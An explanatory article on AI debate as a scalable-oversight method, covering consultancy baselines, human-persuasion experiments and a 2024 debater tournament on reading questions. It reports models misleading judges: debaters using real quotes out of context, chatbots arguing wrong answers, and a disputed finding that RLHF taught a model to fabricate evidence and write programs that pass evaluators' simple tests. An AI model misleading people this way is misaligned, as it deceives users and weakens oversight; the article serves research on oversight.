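# AI debate: can making models more persuasive make their judges more accurate?

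## What is an AI debate, and how are persuasiveness and accuracy measured?

AI debate is a method for checking the answers of AI models that know more than the people relying on them. Two models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Researchers study debate as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work humans cannot easily check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Assessing the finished project takes human judgement, but even an expert would find it very hard to do directly.

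The difficulty behind the method is that persuasive skill works for false answers as well as true ones. A model that can explain a hard point clearly enough to lead a person to the right answer can also talk them out of a correct belief when it defends a wrong one. This matters to anyone building an epistemic tool, meaning software intended to help people reach true beliefs or sound judgements. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described a demanding version of the aim, in which the person comes to understand why an answer is correct instead of deferring to the model. Such a tool has to explain and convince, so it seems to need the same skill that can mislead people.

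### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three were at OpenAI. In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The agents learn by self-play, competing against copies of the same model, as the programs that mastered Go did.

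"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of objections, each from an agent with a reason to find the strongest one, and never has to survey every consideration for and against every destination.

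The proposal rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hoped that, if this holds, training would settle with both agents telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They treated the conjecture as an empirical claim that might be true in some settings and false in others, and offered an analogy with computational complexity theory as one reason for optimism.

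In the game Irving and colleagues described, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experimenters have assigned the answers instead, so that one debater always defends something false. Irving and colleagues also did this in their own experiments, reasoning that if the honest side beats any liar, an agent trained to play as well as possible would become honest.

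### A judge who has not read the story

The proposal concerns AI systems more capable than their judges, but in 2018 there were few such systems to experiment on. Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can share, a set-up usually called information asymmetry. In one game they proposed, two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal a single pixel. The debaters' extra knowledge substitutes for greater ability, and the judge represents a person supervising a system that knows more than they do.

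Most of the experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of reading questions built to test whether models could understand long texts. Twenty-two hired writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Some annotators then answered with only 40 seconds to look at the passage, while others had as long as they liked. The "hard" subset contains the 3,360 of the 6,737 questions that most of the hurried annotators got wrong but the unhurried ones could answer. New readers with unlimited time, by majority vote, correctly answered 89.1% of a sample of these hard questions. These questions therefore have definite answers that readers usually can't find by skimming or searching for keywords.

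*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) turned the hard questions into debates, mostly between human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did the same with large language models (LLMs) as the debaters. Both papers cut the four options down to two, the correct answer and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting. Both also used only science-fiction stories, because nobody can work out from general knowledge what happened to an invented character. This precaution seems to have worked on people, since in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

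In one debate from Khan and colleagues, two models can read a whole story, while a human judge sees only a question about it, two answers and what the debaters write. The story follows Eddie, who is looking for uranium, and the question asks who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Both answers describe her as Eddie's friend and neighbour who goes hiking with him. In answer A, which is correct, the two go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity and enjoy a lunch together. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

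In the first round, Debater A quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium around, and a line about eating their sandwiches and going home. Debater B quotes Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive inside an atomic pile, and claims he says this on the hike. In the second round, A objects that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, well after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. B is writing at the same time and cannot yet see that objection, so B quotes more of the explanation and calls the hike an educational journey. In the third round, after seeing the objection, B mostly concedes the point about timing and argues that Teena goes on learning from Eddie throughout the story. The judge concludes that the isotope conversation seems to have happened at dinner, and chooses A with 85% confidence.

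Software compares each passage that a debater marks as a quote with the text of the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels it as verified if it matches. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way of finding out. But the check confirms only that the words occur in the text, not who speaks them or when, so a debater can still mislead the judge with a real quote, as B nearly did.

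A judge can also be weaker than the debaters because it reasons less well, even when no story is hidden from it. Future models may reason better than their supervisors about material that both can see, and Khan and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this case with programming and logic puzzles. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution, and must decide whether the solution is right. The paper uses proposer-critic debate, in which one model offers its own answer and a second model assesses it, and may agree with it.

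### What a debate is compared with

If a judge gets 80% of questions right after a debate, we need a baseline to tell whether the debate helped. The most important baseline here is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can question it before deciding. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. Khan and colleagues allowed the consultant up to 300 words per round and each of the two debaters up to 150, so that judges had the same amount to read in both settings.

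Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, but a real chatbot is presumably right more than half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of the common practice of training models on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound truthful without being so. Its accuracy figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a real assistant misleads its users, and a better measure of how well a judge copes with an assistant that is as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also ran versions in which the model chooses which answer to defend instead of being assigned one.

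Two further comparisons mark the bottom and top of the range. In the first, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues call the same arrangement direct question-answering. On the QuALITY questions, where guessing would give 50%, the naive language-model judge scored 48% and naive human judges scored 60%. In the second comparison, the judge has the full text. A language-model judge scored 92.5% this way. For human judges, Khan and colleagues took the figure of 89% from the original dataset. They expected the true figure to be higher because they had kept only questions that every unhurried annotator answered correctly.

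With both ends fixed, they could express a result as the share of the gap that a protocol closes:

(accuracy with the protocol − naive accuracy) ÷ (full-text accuracy − naive accuracy)

If a naive judge scores 50%, a judge with the text scores 90% and a judge who has heard a debate scores 70%, the debate has closed half the gap.

The bottom comparison guards against mistaking a judge's prior knowledge for an effect of the debate. These stories are in the public domain, so a language-model judge may have seen them in training and could answer correctly while ignoring the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore argues for recording what judges believe before the debate starts. In one of its conditions, GPT-5.2's accuracy as the judge rose from 84.85% before the debate to 90.40% after it, so the second figure alone would greatly overstate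 the debate's effect.

### Two measurements that can come apart

Persuasiveness is how often judges pick the answer a model argues for, also called its win rate. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues had the two debaters in each match swap sides and averaged the results. To rank many debaters at once they used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. A player's rating comes from its wins and losses against various opponents, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

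predicted win rate of player 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating 2 − rating 1) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of matches, and a lead of 200 points about 76%.

Persuasiveness is a useful measure because it doesn't require anyone to know which answer is right, so developers can train or select models for it on questions that nobody has settled. Measuring judge accuracy, or how often the judge picks the correct answer, requires an answer key. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of debaters in 2024 to find out whether judge accuracy rises with persuasiveness.

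Accuracy in debates was measured in matches between copies of the same model. The two copies are equally skilled, so each wins half its matches overall if they take turns defending the correct answer. The judge's accuracy is the share of matches won by the copy defending the correct answer. In principle, this share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, however persuasive the model is. If the 2018 conjecture is right, it should be above 50%.

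Accuracy can also be high because one debater gives up. Models trained to be honest sometimes concede when told to defend a false answer. The judge then chooses correctly, but the result doesn't show how debate works between serious opponents. For this reason Khan and colleagues advise improving debaters by their Elo rating, not by judge accuracy. Win rates are also distorted, because language-model judges favour longer arguments and some favour whichever answer comes in a certain position. The team therefore capped the word count and had each debate judged twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time.

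Accuracy counts a hesitant verdict the same as a certain one, so Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small deduction for each extra round. Without the deduction, a judge who gave the correct answer 85% loses about 0.23 points, one who gave it 50% loses 1 point, and one who gave it 5% loses more than 4. Judges score best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe.

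In consultancy, a model can be very persuasive while its judge is no more accurate than chance. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge 90% of the time, whether it is defending the correct answer or the wrong one. If it defends the correct answer on 50 questions and the wrong answer on another 50, the judge will be right on 45 of the first group but only 5 of the second, which makes 50 correct verdicts out of 100.

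More generally, accuracy equals 50% plus half the difference between the consultant's win rate with correct answers and its win rate with wrong ones. Persuasiveness is the average of those same two rates. Some invented cases:

| Wins when its answer is correct | Wins when its answer is wrong | Persuasiveness | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
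| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The third row shows the highest accuracy any judge can reach against a consultant with a 90% win rate. Above a win rate of 50%, the ceiling on accuracy falls by one point for each point of persuasiveness, reaching 50% when the consultant always wins. A consultant can become more persuasive by defending correct answers better, which raises the judge's accuracy, or by defending wrong answers better, which lowers it. Only an experiment can show which happens when someone tries to make a real model more convincing.

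## What happens to accuracy when a single persuasive AI argues alone?

Several teams have run something close to consultancy with human judges, on questions that have a right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people an online quiz of ten two-option questions, a mix of trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. A fifth worked alone, two-fifths discussed each question by text with another participant, and two-fifths did so with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader argued for the correct answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

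People got 70.2% of the questions right on their own, 82.4% when Claude argued for the correct answer, and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects, with accuracy at 78.0% when they argued for the correct answer and 62.4% when they argued for the wrong one. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude was arguing for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's advantage was 10.3 points when arguing for wrong answers but only 3.5 points for correct ones, perhaps partly because human persuaders already succeeded about 85% of the time when they argued for the truth, which left Claude little room to do better.

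The team ran a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People scored 75.3% on their own, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the correct answer, and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

Quiz takers accepted Claude's wrong answers less often as the quiz went on, with the rate falling by about 1.6 points per question, while their acceptance of its correct answers held roughly steady. After staying at least 80% sure of a correct answer that Claude had argued against, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no such difference. This kind of learning depends on already knowing some of the answers, so it would help much less if a judge couldn't check any of them.

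### Choosing between two index funds

Quiz questions are low-stakes and a little artificial. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, wanted a practical decision in which one option is better beyond dispute. Their participants first chose how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. Only then did they see the fees of two providers, whose funds track the same invented index. Provider A takes 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B takes 6 units from every purchase and 3% of the final value. Someone who invests x per period receives:

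payout = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × index growth

Index growth is the same for both funds, so the better provider depends only on the amount invested. For someone investing 45 units, A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 and B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone investing 100, A gives 89.2 and B gives 91.2. B becomes the better provider between 66 and 67 units. The differences are small, and A has the lower fixed fee while B has the lower percentage fee. Without advice, only 63.7% of people chose the better provider.

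Other participants could chat with an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one provider, chosen at random. When it promoted the better provider, 87.2% of people chose correctly, compared with 34.4% when it promoted the worse one. When asked neutrally which provider was better, the model was correct in 99% of 1,000 trials.

Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more careful if they knew the adviser had an interest in the outcome. In one version the chatbot came from the investor's bank, and another participant, playing the bank, received a bonus if the investor picked the promoted fund. Investors knew the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. This conflict of interest made no significant difference, with 90.0% choosing well after good advice and 35.2% after bad. Human advisers on commission had less influence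 than the chatbot, with 80.1% of investors choosing well after good advice and 48.8% after bad. A smaller group of advisers who said they worked in finance narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The table compares the two experiments. Its last column is the average of the two columns before it and gives the expected accuracy under consultancy.

| Task and persuader | No persuader | Persuader argues for the correct answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
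|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Quiz, paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Second quiz, DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |
| Funds, GPT-5 mini | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Funds, GPT-5 mini as the bank's chatbot | 63.7% | 90.0% | 35.2% | 62.6% |
| Funds, lay human advisers | 63.7% | 80.1% | 48.8% | 64.5% |

People who listened to a persuader of this kind did about as well as people who had none, or slightly worse. In both experiments the AI was more persuasive than the humans, and its listeners were slightly less accurate on average. These differences are only a few points, and the quiz figures are rough. With two options, people's accuracy should equal the rate at which they follow a truthful persuader, but for Claude, Liu and colleagues report a follow rate of 88.6% and an accuracy of 82.4%. Calculating accuracy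 from the follow rates raises the average to 71.5% for Claude's listeners and 74.9% for the human persuaders' listeners, who are still more accurate.

The same figures show how often an AI would need to be on the right side before people gained from listening to it:

break-even share = (accuracy alone − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

This threshold is about 55% for Claude and for the neutrally presented GPT-5 mini, and about 68% for DeepSeek. The estimate assumes that people would trust a more reliable adviser exactly as much as they trusted these, which is probably not quite true. An ordinary assistant should exceed the threshold on most everyday questions, but it may not on hard questions that its users can't check, or when someone with something to sell has chosen which side it argues.

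### When the AI argues for its own answer

In both experiments the AI argued for a randomly assigned side, but assistants more often explain an answer they have reached themselves. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this more common case with 320 people. Each person saw 20 short profiles and used GPT-4o's predictions to help make their own, such as whether a student would pass a class. The model was right about two-thirds of the time on the students and about three-quarters of the time on a second task about people's incomes. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation, which GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

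Accuracy was much the same in all four conditions. People agreed with the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only its prediction. A persuasive style did not increase agreement further, and with the extremely persuasive explanations agreement levelled off and people took longer to decide.

In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra agreement came from cases in which the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction had some sense of when to doubt it, and the explanations weakened that sense. This is probably because GPT-4o explains its wrong predictions as fluently as its right ones, so an explanation gives people a reason to agree without helping them tell whether the prediction is right.

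GPT-4o was not told to mislead anyone in that study, but training can push a model towards misleading people even without being told to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is adjusted to score well on those predictions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training made a model more misleading on QuALITY questions. A small model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and a human evaluator had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct.

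After the model was trained, evaluators approved of its answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the training used ratings of QuALITY answers, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it used general ratings of chatbots. The model learned to cherry-pick evidence or make it up. In a programming task, it learned to write incorrect programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

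These results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and attributed much of the effect to major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to game. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In the ICLR blog version, they add that they don't question that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. That incentive is therefore a sound reason for concern, but the size of the effect that Wen and colleagues measured is not reliable.

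### The quantity of information

The largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive used questions with no correct answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

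The researchers also checked whether what the models told people was true. An AI system with web search rated 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. These ratings measure the accuracy of the models' claims, not the accuracy of judges.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The instructions given to the model mattered more. Models moved people by 8.3 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Best-of-N sampling, in which the team generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive, raised the effect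 of the open-source models by 2.3 points.

Most of these methods made the model produce more checkable claims. Across the different rhetorical instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the study's conditions.

The claims also tended to become less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Best-of-N sampling lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than a version from August 2024 thought to be about the same size, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

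The researchers then estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training. It made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the conditions they tested. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, up from about one, and around 15 true claims, up from around five.

David Rand, an MIT computational social scientist who worked on the study, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies are no more compelling than the truth, but a speaker who needs a huge number of facts is eventually "going to run out of good ones" and will use worse ones. One experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Across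 the whole study, false claims also persuaded no better than true ones once the total number of claims was taken into account. The study didn't measure how many good facts were available on each issue, so the idea that models run out of them is an inference.

### AI against champion debaters

Volume also seems to explain most of AI's advantage over skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, again mostly about UK policy. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary crowd workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters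 voted on which policies to argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points compared with a conversation on a non-political topic. Crowd workers moved it by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's best performers by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point in them. After the coaching, the debaters moved agreement by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

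The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way). The debaters had been writing about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The restrictions cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Liu and colleagues had suggested that part of Claude's advantage came from its confident vocabulary, such as "completely" and "totally". In this study the AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead.

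The AI's advantage over human persuaders also held when real money was involved. People in the final experiment could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years. When the team contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared.

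People were also poor at noticing when a persuader's facts were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot. An opposing speaker might fix this weakness, since it would have a reason to point out false claims that the listener would miss.

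Even so, a fall in factual accuracy doesn't show whether listeners ended up further from the truth. There is no correct level of agreement with a policy, and someone who hears 15 true claims and seven false ones may be better informed than someone who hears only five true ones. A persuader can also mislead without saying anything false. A chatbot promoting Provider A to someone who invests 100 units per period could truthfully say that A's purchase fee is a third of B's and still cost that person money.

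Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a lone AI, called a consultant, became more persuasive. They ran the same test on pairs of opposing debaters.

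## Did more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

With two opposing debaters the trend went the other way, and the judge picked the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues ran these experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which far more capable models have since replaced. Later work, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), has tested debaters trained to win on the same reading task.

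### Three rounds and 900 words

Each debate lasted three rounds, the fewest that let a debater attack the opponent's case and then answer an attack on its own. Before each argument, the prompt instructed the debater to work through some steps in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge could see. In the first round it had to explain the context to someone who had not read the story, in the second to look for the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument, and in the third to answer the opponent's criticisms. Without these instructions, the models often repeated themselves and ignored each other.

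Both debaters received the same prompt, apart from the answer they had to defend. At one stage the team gave the debater with the wrong answer tips on deception. Judges became more accurate, but usually because that debater then admitted it was defending a wrong answer. Small changes in wording could have similar effects. For example, rewriting a short part of the consultant's prompt made consultants concede on an extra 3% of the questions.

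The prompts asked debaters for about 100 words per argument, and software rejected arguments under 70 words or over 150. A transcript had at most 900 words of argument in either protocol. When the team raised the target to 200 or 300 words, a GPT-4-Turbo judge gave debaters higher ratings.

Model judges also needed clear instructions about quotes. With the team's early prompts, a judge believed quotes that the software marked as unverified as readily as verified ones. The team then explained the labels in more detail and tested the new prompt by altering finished transcripts. Relabelling the correct debater's quotes as unverified now lowered the judge's accuracy, and relabelling the incorrect debater's quotes raised it.

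### Picking the most persuasive draft

To test whether judges' accuracy depends on how persuasive the debaters are, the team needed debaters that varied widely in persuasiveness. They created most of them with best-of-N sampling, which makes a model more persuasive without further training.

The debating model writes N drafts of its next argument, and the software checks the quotes in each. A scoring model, GPT-4-Turbo, then reads each draft next to a stock reply from an imaginary opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The scoring model can't see the story either. A draft's score is the probability the scoring model gives to the debater's answer when choosing between the two answers. The highest-scoring draft goes into the debate, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees the rest.

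In one example, a debater had to show that a story's narrator, Corrigan, is suspicious of Gorb, a man who claims to come from another planet. One draft quoted Corrigan saying that he draws the line at being swindled himself, then quoted his curt goodbye to Gorb, and scored 99.98%. Another quoted Corrigan's annoyance and pointed out that he never expresses any admiration for Gorb. It scored about 95% and was less likely to be used. The scoring model has no answer key, so the same procedure applies to a debater defending the wrong answer.

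The team also used critique-and-refinement, in which a critic model that can read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, often suggesting better quotes. A scoring model picks the most helpful criticism, and the debater rewrites its argument. This made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N sampling worked better. With 16 model calls, choosing the best of 16 drafts beat combining four drafts with eight criticisms. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognizing a good argument.

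Writing more than about 16 drafts did not help GPT-4-Turbo any further. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, training it further on 1,063 arguments by human debaters who had won. It improved but still lost to an ordinary Claude 2.0. Including examples of winning debates in a model's prompt helped very little.

### The tournament

The tournament had twenty debaters: seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1 and five of GPT-3.5-Turbo, with different numbers of drafts and criticisms, and a plain Claude 1.3. Playing every pair would have taken 190 matches, so the team used a Swiss system, common in chess, which in each round pairs debaters that have similar rankings and have not yet played each other. The ratings were stable enough to stop after four rounds and 40 matches.

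Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued both sides of every question. GPT-4-Turbo judged the matches as they were played, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo later judged the same transcripts. The table gives the first-named debater's win rate in five matches.

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (32 drafts) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (8 drafts) | 82% | 75% | 70% |
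| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16 drafts) against GPT-3.5-Turbo (1 draft) | 77% | 73% | 64% |
| Claude 2.1 (4 drafts) against Claude 2.1 (1 draft) | 60% | 59% | 55% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (16 drafts) against Claude 2.1 (16 drafts) | 54% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (16 drafts) against GPT-4-Turbo (32 drafts) | 51% | 51% | 50% |

Better judges separated good arguments from bad ones more sharply, which spread the debaters' ratings over a wider range. In the most lopsided matches, for example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were closer to even than GPT-4-Turbo's. A debater's persuasiveness depended most on its underlying model, but extra drafts could make up for some of the difference between models. In the three judges' combined ranking, Claude 2.1 with eight drafts finished above GPT-4-Turbo with one.

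### Separate ratings for the right and wrong answer

Each debater received an aggregate Elo rating, based on its win rate averaged over both sides. Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to give it two more ratings, one for its performance when defending the correct answer and one for when it was defending the incorrect answer. Under the usual chess formula,

chance that debater 1, defending the correct answer, beats debater 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((debater 2's incorrect rating − debater 1's correct rating) ÷ 400))

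The aggregate rating uses the same formula, with the two aggregate ratings in place of the correct and incorrect ones. A program searched for the ratings that minimized the squared differences between the predicted and actual win rates. Ratings are meaningful only relative to one another, so the team fixed the rating of Claude 2.1 with one draft at zero.

When a debater plays a copy of itself, both sides have the same two ratings, so the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between them:

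judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400)), where gap = correct rating − incorrect rating

Some invented ratings show how this works:

| Correct rating | Incorrect rating | Gap | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| 50 | 150 | −100 | 36% |

Making a debater more persuasive improves its judge's accuracy only if it helps the correct side more than the incorrect side. For example, if a debater's rating rises from 50 to 150 when it argues for the correct answer and from −50 to 50 when it argues for the incorrect one, it would beat its old self about 64% of the time. Its judge would be no more accurate, because both ratings rose by the same amount.

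### The gap widened

In the tournament, models were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings.

The team then measured accuracy by having each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions that had not appeared in the tournament, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The questions were new so that a debater couldn't score well on both measures just because one set of questions suited it. Accuracy rose strongly with the aggregate rating. In the main comparison of protocols, where the debaters were GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, the judge was right 76% of the time, equivalent to a rating gap of about 200 points.

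This is a correlation across 20 debaters built from four models. The better debaters were mostly the more capable models, so general ability could explain some of the trend. But the team found the same pattern when they plotted only the versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo that used best-of-N sampling, where much of the difference in skill comes from the number of drafts.

Concessions by debaters probably don't explain the rise in accuracy either. Drafts that concede should score badly, so they should be chosen less often as the number of drafts increases. Fewer concessions would lower accuracy, but it rose.

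Accuracy can rise with persuasiveness even if the model that scores debaters' drafts doesn't have exactly the same preferences as the judge, but a poor match can weaken the trend. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both scored the drafts and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, chose the drafts instead, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker. But accuracy still rose with persuasiveness when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates whose drafts GPT-4-Turbo had chosen.

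The better debaters also included more verified quotes, chose longer ones and made up fewer quotes. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotes, so becoming more persuasive to it partly meant finding better evidence in the story. A judge that was easily swayed by confident language would reward different behavior.

Khan and colleagues call the result "weak evidence" for the 2018 conjecture about debaters that play as well as possible. Choosing among 16 or 32 drafts is a mild way of making a model more persuasive, and long training could teach it strategies that no ordinary draft contains.

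### Debate compared with consultancy

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts as both the debaters and the consultant.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full story | 92.5% | 89% (from the original dataset) |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story, while consultancy closed about 13%. For human judges, debate closed nearly all of the gap if people who read the story answer 89% of the questions correctly. That figure is probably too low for careful readers, and if they could answer every question correctly, debate would have closed 70% of the gap.

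Consultancy raised people's accuracy by 18 points, whereas quiz takers and investors who listened to a lone persuader in other experiments ended up about as accurate as they started. This is probably because the judges in consultancy knew almost nothing beforehand, so they had little accuracy to lose, and because the consultants' quotes were real. By the earlier formula, an accuracy of 78% means that consultants won 56 percentage points more often when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

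Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo on each debate raised its accuracy as a judge by about 4 more points. The same method lowered accuracy in consultancy by up to half a point. A more capable judge model also did better after debates but hardly any better after consultancies.

Extra rounds did not help model judges. In debates of up to six rounds, they did best after one or two, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly after the second. As the rounds went on, however, the team's scoring model gave higher probabilities to the correct debater's drafts and lower ones to the incorrect debater's. These results make it hard to tell how much of debate's benefit came from the debaters' replies to each other and how much from the judge seeing the best evidence for both answers.

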